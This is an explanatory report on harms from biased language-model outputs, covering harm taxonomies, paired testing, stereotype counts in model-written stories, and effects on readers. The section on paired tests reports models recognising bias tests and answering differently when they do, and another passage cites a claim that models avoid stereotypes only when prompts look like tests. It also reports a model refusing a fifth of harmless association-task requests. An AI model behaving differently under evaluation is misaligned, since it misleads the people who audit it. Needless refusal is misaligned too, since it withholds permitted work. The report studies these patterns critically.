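# Harms from biased language model outputs: stereotypes, unequal treatment and misinformation

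## What is a biased output, and when does it count as a harm?

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to draft letters, sort job applications, ask about symptoms and do homework. A biased output is text that differs systematically by social group, without a good reason, in how it portrays the group or serves its members. For example, it is not bias when a model mentions prostate checks to men but not to women, because there is a good medical reason for the difference.

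A biased output is a harm only if somebody ends up worse off. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from writers who move from bias to harm without noticing the difference.

### How a model learns, and where bias gets in

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a passage (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). It assigns a probability to every possible next word, then its internal numbers are adjusted to make the word that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of words, this training enables the model to produce fluent text, but also leads it to reproduce patterns that no one chose. If "she" follows "nurse" more often than "he" does in the training text, the model's probabilities come to reflect that, even though no developer wrote a rule that nurses are women.

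So it matters whose text a model is trained on. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace where that text comes from in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a long survey from Stanford University. Most developers draw on Common Crawl, a set of monthly snapshots of part of the open web. It is weighted heavily towards English and contains a good deal of hate speech. A small, active minority of users writes most of the web. Developers then filter out what they consider poor text, and filters built to favour pages resembling Wikipedia tend to keep writing from wealthy, educated, urban places and discard minority dialects. One widely used multilingual collection holds 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers.

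After this first stage, the model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Developers therefore train it further on sample requests with good answers, and then on human ratings. A rater sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to fit a second program, the reward model, which gives any response a score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers a response with score a to one with score b with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

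The formula gives each response a single score. If raters from two communities disagree about which answer is respectful, it treats their disagreement as noise around one correct value, and the score ends up closer to the larger group's view. The raters are often few or unrepresentative. Ziems and colleagues mention one alignment dataset that relied on 28 in-house annotators and another that used over 13,000 volunteers. In the second, 89.1% of annotators identified as male and the median age was 26. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of how reward models score African American Language, points out that even this much is unknown for most reward datasets.

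*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models fit the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models prefer continuations that go against the stereotype when the subject is race or religion, but stereotyped ones when it is gender or profession. Because these preferences run in opposite directions, the average bias across the four subjects is near zero, which makes the average a poor measure of bias here.

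### Four kinds of harm

Representational harm comes from how a text portrays a group. For example, a parent asks a chatbot for bedtime stories set in a hospital, and the doctors are always men and the nurses always women. Allocational harm occurs when a group receives less of something that matters, such as jobs, care or money. If a letting agent uses a model to shortlist tenants, the model might rank applicants with Arabic names below others with the same income. Quality-of-service harm occurs when the system works less well for some users. A Javanese speaker who asks about a tax form in her own language might get a vaguer answer than an English speaker would. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive, and it does harm when people rely on it. For instance, a student might ask about crime in his city, receive an invented statistic that blames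 immigrants, and put it in an essay.

The first two names go back to a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*, by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Crawford presented the distinction to a large audience in a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference. Gizmodo (2017) reported her point that "bias" already had a technical meaning for her listeners, related to errors of estimation and skewed samples, and that they talked much less about unequal effects on different populations. The distinction gave them terms for two such effects, which occur when a system withholds something from people or misrepresents them.

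Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) widened the scheme in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. They collected 210 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms described in 172 of them into five themes. The first three, representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms, were already familiar. The fourth, interpersonal harm, covers damage to relations between people and to a person's sense of control, including stalking and loss of privacy. The fifth, societal harm, covers effects on whole systems such as politics, culture and the environment. It includes misinformation, which they list under "information harms".

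Their scheme covers all kinds of algorithms, so some of its best evidence concerns technology other than language models. For quality of service, they cite speech recognition systems with a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. They also warn that the categories overlap. When software transcribes a job applicant's recorded interview badly, she receives poor service, and if she loses the job because of it, she also suffers an allocational harm. Their review of published research can only cover what researchers chose to write about, and most of that work took a Western point of view.

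### What the word "bias" leaves out

Researchers who have a list of harms still need to decide which outputs to count. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained what was harmful about the behaviour they measured, or to whom. The term "racial bias" covered three quite different findings: that a system placed African American names closer to unpleasant words, scored the emotion of a sentence differently when the name in it changed, or rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. The third would need a different remedy because it concerns text by Black people, while the first two concern text about them.

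Blodgett and colleagues found that thirty of the papers they reviewed gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The others typically measured a stereotype and assumed it would lead to allocational harm, usually through a résumé filter. Blodgett and colleagues argued that representational harm is bad in its own right, and that researchers should not need an unmeasured effect on hiring to justify studying it.

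The survey predates modern chatbots. More than a third of its papers examined embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a program, and only 17 dealt with language modelling or dialogue. Its complaint is still relevant, though. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports interviews with 12 people whose job is to check language-model products for such harms. They often wanted to use the published measures but could not. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten measuring tools on ten leading models and found that which models ranked as most biased depended on the tool.

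In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) tried to repair the definitions. Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed, separates three things in any utterance: the words themselves (the locution), what the words do as a piece of language (the illocution), and what happens in the world as a result (the perlocution). When someone says "Can you pass the salt?", the illocution is a request, and the perlocution might be that someone passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues place stereotyping, demeaning and erasure at the second level, as things a system's text does, and harm at the third. They base this on how a human reader takes the text and do not attribute intentions to the program.

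Their definitions run as follows.

- Stereotyping treats the members of a group as like one another and unlike other people in some characteristic, and implies that the characteristic marks a genuine member. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine." Flattering generalisations count too.
- Demeaning lowers a group by setting it apart from others, without any suggestion that the trait makes someone a genuine member: "Obviously bisexuals are messed up."
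- Erasure denies or blurs a difference that matters to people, as in "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing."

These distinctions affect what researchers count. FairPrism, a dataset of 5,000 prompts and machine responses with human labels, treats sentences like "Sally is terrible at math" as somewhat stereotyping because a reader may assume Sally is a woman. Corvi and colleagues do not count this sentence because nothing in it links Sally's math ability to her sex. Because of this difference alone, two teams could publish different rates of stereotyping for the same model.

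The scheme is less convincing about when harm occurs. Corvi and colleagues say that a representational harm occurs when an output further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, and that this happens as soon as the system produces the text. They therefore settle by definition whether an output has this effect, which one would like to find out by investigation. Their position is also hard to reconcile with their own view that the meaning of a machine's text depends on its reader, since it implies that a stereotype nobody reads has already done harm.

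In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) reviewed existing definitions of representational harm and found that nearly all refer to observable behaviour, such as derogatory language, discrimination and incitement, and leave out what goes on in people's minds. Suppose a lender's algorithm wrongly labels a woman a credit risk but approves her loan anyway. She loses no money, but if she sees the label and comes to think less of herself, she has still suffered. A measure based only on behaviour would miss this.

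A definition based only on behaviour also tends to assume that people who encounter a negative association will accept it, when they reason, argue and have experiences of their own. Negative associations are not always wrong, either. A text that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may describe the economy correctly, and removing the association could lead to loans for people who lack the support to repay them.

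Chien and Danks would therefore measure changes in belief and feeling directly, using questionnaires already validated by psychologists, such as a four-item scale of perceived competence. They acknowledge that surveys after every chat would annoy users and skew the answers, and that some effects might take years of follow-up to detect. Their own demonstration annotates a ChatGPT conversation about football stars with the harms it might cause, but doesn't measure whether it caused them. Corvi and colleagues regard the two schemes as complementary, which seems right, since one describes what a text does and the other describes its effects on people.

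### From a biased text to a worse life

Put together, these arguments suggest a chain with four links:

1. A model produces biased text.
2. Someone meets that text.
3. That person comes to believe something different, or makes a different decision.
4. Somebody is worse off as a result.

Most research tests the first link, because this requires only a model and a list of prompts. StereoTales, a study of stereotypes in model-written stories, is one example. A hiring experiment with 528 people tests the third link.

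The fourth link can't be inferred from the first, because nobody can guess the factors in between from the model's text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes an unfairly cool summary for 10% of the letting agent's applicants from some group. The agent reads half of those summaries and relies on the application form for the rest. The summaries she reads change her mind in one case in five, and half of the people she turns away as a result find an equally good flat the same week. The share of applicants left worse off is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.5%, whereas a study of the model alone would report 10%. Among a million applicants, 0.5% is still 5,000 people.

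We can't reliably infer from a model's stereotyped associations that it will make stereotyped decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models that found no dependable correlation between the two, though those models were older and simpler. Later results are mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that some studies found weak links and others found stronger ones, particularly when people steer a model with prompts. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured bias in associations and in tasks the same way, and found that biases from the first stage of training can carry over into tasks. A stereotype in a model's story is therefore a reason to test its hiring advice, but does not show that the advice is biased.

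The chain is shorter for some harms. When a company lets a model reject applicants automatically, nobody reads the output before the decision is made. A user who gets a useless answer in her own language is badly served immediately. If a text humiliates the person who reads it, the hurt is itself the worse outcome, even if the reader never loses money or work because of it.

### The paired test

Researchers most often test the first link with a paired test, in which they send a model the same request twice and change only a sign of group membership. The method is older than language models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts that labour economists sent employers identical résumés under White-sounding and Black-sounding names, and the résumés with White-sounding names received more calls back.

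A researcher might give a language model a résumé for a receptionist's job with the name "Emily" at the top, ask for a rating out of ten, and then repeat the request with the name "Lakisha". If Emily averages 7.4 and Lakisha 7.1 over several hundred résumés, the qualifications cannot explain the gap, because they are identical for both names. This tests for counterfactual fairness, which *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes as the condition that an output would not change if the person had belonged to another group.

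That is a strength, because ordinary records of who got which job can never hold everything else equal. But inferring bias from the gap can go wrong in several ways.

The first is noise, because models change their answers for trivial reasons. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, 919 medical exam questions and switched the patient's gender. The answer changed 14.9% of the time, but it also changed 14.1% of the time when they only reworded a single sentence. When they rechecked an earlier study of patient gender and writing style against this kind of baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Even with this correction, Yang and colleagues still found a clear gender bias on a task where a model guesses people's occupations from short biographies. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality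 Assurance System* (2026), where models graded call-centre staff, Claude 4 Sonnet's verdicts changed in 5.41% of the identity-swapped cases, against a baseline of 1.33%.

Noise can also hide a real effect. Suppose a model approves applicants 55% of the time under one name and 45% under another, with each run independent. If researchers submit the same application twice under the same name, the two verdicts differ 49.5% of the time by chance, whichever name they use. If they submit it once under each name, the verdicts differ 50.5% of the time. The ten-point gap in approval rates raises the rate of changed answers by only one point. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that, for a yes-or-no decision, a real difference in approval rates adds only its square to the background rate of changed answers. A rate of changes no higher than the noise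 is therefore no proof of fairness, so researchers have to count which way the answers change.

A name like "Lakisha" may suggest a social class as well as a race, and it may also be less familiar. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked several models what such names conveyed. One model judged 93% of the Black-coded names to be of lower status, while another judged none of them to be. A difference in how a model treats two names may therefore reflect class rather than race, which would still be unfair, but to a partly different set of people.

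Newer models often recognize that they are being tested for bias, which employers in the old experiments seldom did. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups survived correction for multiple testing. When asked to rank four copies of one application under different names, the models declared a tie every time. When asked separately what such a request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They did both just as readily when the copies differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of how the models treat race. When the applications varied in quality, the models rarely identified the request as a test, and being listed first helped a candidate about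 as much as belonging to any group, or more. Vohra and Ravikiran do not conclude that the models are unbiased. For rankings in lending and triage, their test was too coarse to rule out a penalty as large as one that an earlier study had reported.

A paired test also cannot show whether a difference is justified. Some diseases are more common in one sex, so a changed diagnosis may be medically appropriate, and someone who knows the task has to make that judgement. The test can also miss harm, because a model that condescends to every applicant equally will pass. Finally, the test measures only the model's answer. Finding out whether a letting agent follows a rating of 7.1 requires an experiment with human participants.

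## How do stereotypes appear in what models write, and how often?

A model can evidently score almost perfectly on a test for stereotyping and still write stereotypes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, scores 99.7% on BBQ, one of the best-known of these tests. But when researchers asked it for short stories about Jewish characters, it gave them jobs in business, finance or law at least twice as often as it did characters of all religions combined.

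Parrish and colleagues published BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, in 2022. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and BBQ's questions are multiple choice. Each question describes a scene with two people from different groups. In an invented example, Ahmed and Peter both went to see the landlord about late rent, and the model is asked who had not paid. It can answer Ahmed, Peter or "can't tell". Nothing in the scene shows who had not paid, so "can't tell" is correct and picking Ahmed is marked wrong. A companion version adds that Peter had missed two payments, which makes Peter the correct answer, so a model that always chose "can't tell" would score poorly.

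Free writing has no "can't tell" option, so if a user asks for a story about a tenant who is behind with the rent, the model has to give the tenant a name. Choosing Ahmed is not a stereotype on its own. A stereotype becomes visible only when someone reads several hundred of the model's stories and finds that tenants in arrears are called Ahmed much more often than tenants who pay on time.

### A count across 650,000 stories

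In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) counted such patterns in stories written by 23 recent models in 10 languages. Six of the seven authors work for Giskard AI, a company that tests AI systems and so stands to gain if standard benchmarks miss faults. The study's method had four steps.

1. They wrote prompts that each fix one trait of the main character, such as "woman", "Muslim" or "low income", and one situation, such as playing chess or going to the hospital. With 79 traits and 36 situations, that makes 2,844 prompts in each language. Every model answered every prompt once, with a story of about 200 words, which comes to some 650,000 stories.
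2. Three smaller models read each story and filled in a form with 19 entries about the character, including age, religion, income and type of job. The majority answer counted. If there was no majority, or the story gave no evidence, the entry stayed "unknown".
3. For each model, the researchers tested whether fixing one trait changed how often another trait appeared. They kept a pair of traits if chance was an unlikely explanation for the link and the link was strong enough.
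4. They asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each surviving pair reinforced a harmful stereotype.

They measured the strength of a link by its lift, which is how many times more often a trait appears with one group than it does overall:

Lift(a,b) = P(B=b | A=a) / P(B=b)

Here A=a is the trait that the prompt fixed and B=b is a trait that the model added. For gender, the prompts specify a man, a woman or a non-binary person, and each model wrote 360 stories for each. As an invented example, suppose an administrative job appears in 36 of a model's stories about women, 6 of those about men and 3 of those about non-binary people. That is 36/360, or 10%, of the stories about women and 45/1,080, or about 4.2%, of all the stories. The lift is 10/4.2, or about 2.4, which is above the study's threshold of 2.

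A lopsided pattern can have a high lift and still be rare. In this example, 324 of the 360 women have some other job, or none, so a person who reads one story will probably see no stereotype. The threshold also excludes some common patterns. Lift can never exceed 1/P(B=b), so it can't reach 2 for any trait that more than half of the characters share. If a model gave steady jobs to 90% of men and 50% of everyone else, the lift for men would be only 1.4, and the study would discard the link.

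### What the stories contained

The procedure identified 1,580 different associations. Each person rated 50 of them on a five-point scale, so about eight people judged each one. Le Jeune and colleagues called an association harmful if its median rating was 4 or more. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, alongside about 200 harmless ones. Harmful ones made up 15% of all associations, not 15% of stories.

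The list of harmful associations is mixed. Twelve models linked Jewish characters with business, finance and law, a pattern most raters said was not common in real life. Three models gave women administrative jobs. All 23 models placed non-binary characters in the arts, gave low-income characters little schooling, and connected poor health with disability. The link between poor health and disability is close to a truism, and it is hard to see whom it harms in a story. But it counts as much towards a model's total as the link between Jewish characters and finance. The raters also saw only pairs of traits, not the stories, so they could not tell whether a story treated its character with contempt or sympathy.

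Larger models did no better than smaller ones, with a median of 34 harmful associations for small models, 30 for medium ones and 33 for large ones. More capable models, as measured by ratings on a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, produced slightly more harmful associations (a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models). That correlation only just reached statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that capability makes the problem worse, but there is no sign here that the problem goes away as models improve. Between a fifth and a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute this overlap to shared training text and similar methods of further training, which is plausible, though they did not test it.

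The harmful associations that a model produced depended heavily on the language of the prompt. When the researchers analysed each language separately, about half of these associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to portray immigrants from Latin America as poorly educated. Models linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages that they associate with developing countries. Other stereotypes, such as the female office assistant, appeared in all ten languages. A developer who tests a model only in English will therefore miss many of the stereotypes it produces in Hindi or Italian.

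There is good reason to think that 20 to 45 is an undercount. The raters all lived in one country and 90% of them were White, so they may have missed stereotypes that readers in other countries would recognise. On the other hand, the prompt told the models to reveal the character's background and suggested details such as ethnicity, religion, education and immigration status. A parent asking for a bedtime story would not do that, so the models may have produced more stereotypes than they would in ordinary use. The study is good evidence of which associations a model relies on when it has to invent a person, but it doesn't reliably show how often ordinary users see them.

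Finding an association also doesn't explain why models make it. In English, several models linked Christian characters to little schooling. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that this link comes mostly from how the models portray working-class Latin Americans, whom they tend to make Christian, rather than from Christianity itself.

### Asking for fewer stereotypes

Le Jeune and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to the prompt, using a separate set of 3,555 prompts. One version asked for a story with "a focus on fairness and objectivity", and another told the model not to rely on stereotypes. They counted only associations that at least two models produced.

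| Instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Be fair and objective | 379 | 94 |
| Do not rely on stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

Asking for fairness had no measurable effect. Forbidding stereotypes clearly reduced the total, by about a sixth. Harmful associations fell by a similar proportion, from 94 to 81, but that drop was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Forbidding stereotypes takes little effort and probably helps a little, but most of the harmful associations remain.

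A developer might instead have a model check stories for stereotypes before anyone reads them. When the 23 models rated the associations that the human panel also rated, their ratings agreed fairly well with the panel's (a rank correlation of 0.62). The models were more lenient than people about stereotypes involving income, education, employment and religion, and slightly stricter about gender, but the differences were at most about a third of a point on the five-point scale. Many of the harmful associations the models produced involved income, education and employment, so a model checking its own stories would be more lenient than people on topics where it often produces stereotypes.

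### The same groups in different tasks

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's bias changes with the kind of task. They work for Enkrypt AI, another company whose business is testing AI systems. They tested seven models on seven tasks, using about 45,000 prompts. Most of the models were smaller, cheaper versions such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some prompts asked directly which of two people should hold authority, while others had the model finish a sentence, fill in a blank or continue a scene. The score was the share of answered prompts on which the model made the stereotyped choice, so 0.5 means no leaning either way.

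In Kumar and colleagues' central example, a model declines to say whether a Brahmin (the highest Indian caste) or a Chamar (a caste long treated as untouchable) should lead a temple committee. But when given a sentence about a person considered "pure and sacred", with a blank for the caste, it fills in "Brahmin". They conclude that safety training teaches models to avoid stereotypes when a question looks like a bias test, but leaves the stereotypes in place elsewhere.

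The study's own results show that the task clearly matters, but not that models avoid stereotypes when a prompt looks like a bias test. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 when it judged which of two scenarios was more plausible, meaning it mostly went against the stereotype, while the average across all models on sentence completion was 0.815. The direct questions about authority look most like a bias test, yet models refused only 16.1% of them and gave the stereotyped answer to 98% of the rest. Even if every refusal counts as a good answer, models gave the stereotyped answer to about 82% of all the authority questions, compared with about 74% of the sentence completion prompts. They also chose the stereotyped option almost every time they filled in a blank. GPT-5.4-mini gave the stereotyped answer every time it answered a question about authority, but only 57% of the time when it completed sentences.

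The answer options probably explain part of the contrast with BBQ. BBQ lets a model reply that it can't tell, while the questions about authority offered only two people, so a model could avoid choosing only by refusing to answer. The fill-in-the-blank results are also hard to interpret, because many people in India did consider Brahmins pure, and a model that completes such a sentence with "Brahmin" may be correctly reporting a prejudice.

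A more convincing finding is that models refuse negative stereotypes more often than positive ones. In the fill-in-the-blank task, they refused 8.7% of the prompts that tied a caste to something bad, such as being polluted, but only 1.0% of those that tied a caste to something good. For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. Safety training seems to have dealt better with negative stereotypes, but reserving "pure" for Brahmins ranks the castes just as much as applying "polluted" to Chamars does.

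### Extra words for unfamiliar pairings

Some researchers look for bias in how a model arrives at an answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and researchers can count the tokens (words or pieces of words) in those steps. Lee and Lai (2025) used this count to adapt the Implicit Association Test, a well-known psychological experiment, in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026). In the human version, people press one key for, for example, White faces and pleasant words and another for Black faces and unpleasant words, and then the pairings switch. Most people take longer to respond to pairings that go against a common association, and psychologists read the delay as a sign of the association's strength.

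A model has no reaction time in this sense, so Lee and Lai counted reasoning tokens instead. In one test, they told each model to sort men under "career" and women under "family", then gave it the word "Steve". In the other condition, they reversed the rule. They ran ten such tests on five models: OpenAI's o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-3 8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All five date from 2025, and newer models have replaced them.

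Four of the models generally used more tokens when the rule went against the stereotype. For o3-mini the increase averaged 53%. On race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the rule agreed with the stereotype.

These extra tokens could reflect an association that interferes with the task, or caution about a sensitive subject. Claude's behavior fits the second explanation well. Its reasoning included discussion of the relevance of bias in 88% of cases and often mentioned the Implicit Association Test by name. Claude also refused 21% of the requests, and 84% of those refusals came when the rule matched the stereotype.

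Caution explains the other models' results less well. Lee and Lai could read the reasoning of three of them, and it discussed bias in under 4% of cases. Stronger evidence is that all five models, including Claude, used extra tokens when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, a task developers have no reason to train models to be cautious about. The simplest explanation is that models use more tokens to follow any rule that reverses a familiar association, whether it involves insects or women. OpenAI doesn't show o3-mini's reasoning, so caution could still explain that model's results, which include some of the largest effects. o3-mini refused mostly when the rule went against the stereotype, the opposite of Claude's pattern.

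The number of tokens may also be a poor measure of a model's effort. Quanta Magazine reported on research in which removing half of a model's written reasoning barely affected its performance. Long reasoning does not harm anyone by itself, either. In these tests the models could still follow the rule, and put Steve under "family", after any number of extra tokens. Lee and Lai suggest that the extra processing might lower the quality of a model's reasoning in harder cases, but they did not test this.

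Evidence on whether reasoning reduces stereotyping is mixed. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that turning on reasoning reduced bias on association tests by up to 91%, with large differences between models and topics. But Sorich (2026) examined 36,000 clinical vignettes and found that the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 frequently repeated racial and gender stereotypes about common illnesses.

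### People and ideas that go missing

A model can also misrepresent a group by never mentioning it. Dhingra (2026) counts this as erasure in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, because the group is statistically invisible across the model's outputs, even if no single text denies that it exists. StereoTales is poorly suited to finding erasure because its prompts specify the group in advance.

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models leave religion out of their answers. The researchers come from a consortium of faith-based universities that includes Brigham Young and Notre Dame. They gave 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 150 questions about topics such as grief, forgiveness and infidelity, none of which mentioned religion. A judging model then checked each answer for any reference to a religion, religious practice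 or religious leader. Only about 8% of answers contained one. When 1,125 Americans were surveyed on whether an answer to such a question would refer to religion, the average response was "maybe".

The study's design partly explains that gap. The researchers began with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which models and people differed most, so the 8% does not describe everyday questions in general. The survey also asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, who may know each other's faith, not a chatbot addressing a stranger. Some of the chosen questions are odd tests of erasure. For "How old is the universe?", a model loses the point if it gives the age and leaves out creation stories.

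The scoring also looks unreliable in places. GPT-5.4's advice to someone who regretted a year of mistakes received no credit, although it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor". The paper also contradicts itself. According to its abstract and discussion, models mention religion less when the subject is grief than when it is the meaning of life, but according to its results section they mention it more.

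The underlying point holds despite these problems. Models often suggest a therapist or a friend and seldom a priest or an imam, and a religious user could read a hundred helpful answers without finding a false or insulting sentence. Every answer leaves out almost everything, so whether this omission counts as erasure, and as a harm, depends on what the answers should have included. Survey respondents' expectations are only one possible standard for deciding that.

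Erasure and stereotyping were both much cruder a few years ago. For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 texts between August and November 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Llama 2, PaLM 2 and Claude 2.0. They asked for stories set in the United States about school, work and relationships. In half of the scenarios, one character was in a stronger position, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. They used voter records to estimate the race that each character's first name suggested.

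Minority groups hardly appeared in stories with a single successful character, and in stories with a strong and a weak character, they were mostly the weak one. Claude 2.0 made "Juan" the struggling student 1,380 times and the star student once, a far greater imbalance than in any real classroom. Shieh and colleagues used different prompts and measures from StereoTales, so comparing the two studies can't show how much models improved between them. The five models Shieh and colleagues tested are long out of date.

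### How often it happens in ordinary use

Researchers wrote the prompts for nearly all of these tests to find bias. Learning what happens in ordinary use requires real chats, most of which are held by the companies. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's records of ChatGPT conversations. They studied fairness towards the person typing, which they call first-person fairness, rather than fairness towards a job applicant or borrower whom someone else is assessing.

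ChatGPT can store a user's name. In a very large paired test, researchers took the opening messages of real chats and generated replies to each as if the user had different names, such as Mary in one run and John in another. A language model then compared the two replies and judged whether the difference between them reinforced a harmful stereotype. One message asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The pair counts as a stereotype if Mary gets early childhood projects and John gets engineering ones, and as a reverse stereotype if the replies are swapped.

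Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped pairs to allow for random variation in the replies. For example, if 30 of 10,000 pairs were stereotyped and 25 were reversed, the net rate would be 0.05%.

Across random English messages, the net rate for gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model tested. Rates were highest in story writing, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, exceeded 2%. Every other model stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the accuracy or clarity of replies to men and women, or to users of different races. Ratings for racial stereotypes were mostly lower than for gender, but they are less reliable because the judging model's ratings matched human ratings less closely on race.

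The study also compared finished models with earlier versions that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards higher-scoring responses. Bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in the finished models. In one example, the early version of GPT-4o-mini answered the question "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants for a user named Melissa and one about chromosomes for a user named Anthony. The finished version gave both users the answer 11.

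These rates are reassuring, but OpenAI was examining its own products, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the same private chats. The figures are also from 2024. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document a developer issues about a new model) gives a more recent figure of 99.7%, but that is a score on test questions and cannot be turned into a rate per conversation.

The method also detects only differences that the user's name causes. If Mary and John each ask for a hospital story and both get a male surgeon and a female nurse, the replies match and the pair adds nothing to the rate, even though both readers have seen the stereotype. StereoTales would detect that pattern. This is why StereoTales can find stereotypes in every model while the other study finds them in fewer than one pair of replies in a thousand.

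A small rate can still produce many cases. If a chatbot sends 100 million replies a day (an invented figure) and the user's name tilts 0.1% of them towards a stereotype, that is 100,000 replies. If p is the chance of such a reply in each conversation, a user's chance of getting at least one in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. That chance is 63% after 1,000 conversations if p is 0.1%, and 87% after 100 if p is 2%, the rate for GPT-3.5-turbo's stories.

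The formula assumes that every conversation carries the same risk, but the risk varies predictably with how people use the chatbot. Someone who uses it only to fix spreadsheets may never receive a stereotyped reply, while someone who writes stories with it every evening will receive far more than the average. Neither is likely to notice. Mary, for example, sees the nursery projects, which are a sensible answer to her question, but not what the chatbot would have sent to John.

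## Does reading biased text change what people believe or how they feel?

In experiments, biased machine output has changed people's judgements within a single session. There is far less evidence that the change lasts, and some of the clearest results come from studies of pictures and simple algorithms rather than text.

A reader might learn a stereotype from reading it repeatedly, as many people suspect happens with television and advertising. A writer might adopt a model's slant while drafting with it. A member of the stereotyped group might feel hurt, or might do worse at a task because the stereotype is on her mind. Each possible effect needs its own experiment, because a person can reject a stereotype completely and still be upset by it.

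### Learning a bias by repetition

The best evidence that people learn a machine's bias comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 people. The main experiment tested how people judge facial expressions, not social groups. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. "More sad" was correct exactly half of the time, but people chose it 53% of the time.

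Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets. The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the faces don't reliably predict the answers, a program can still improve its score by choosing the more common answer more often. To check this, they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it then chose "more sad" every time.

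Next, 50 new people did the task alongside the program. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could then change their own. Counting only their first answers, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the program and 56.3% while working with it, rising to 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave these first answers before seeing the program's, so they had picked up its habit and were not just copying its answers. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

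Of these experiments, the one closest to testing a social stereotype used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written requests. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results were White men. Participants saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at the generated photos, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. They picked White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the photos and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

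The two groups' changes therefore differed by about seven percentage points. With only 100 people in total, though, the real difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 points. Cohen's d, which divides the difference by how much people vary, was 0.46. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Participants knew that the photos were meant to show financial managers, and they chose financial managers right after seeing them. Some may have taken the photos as a hint about the expected answer without changing their minds about who does the job. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that they did not test whether the effect lasted.

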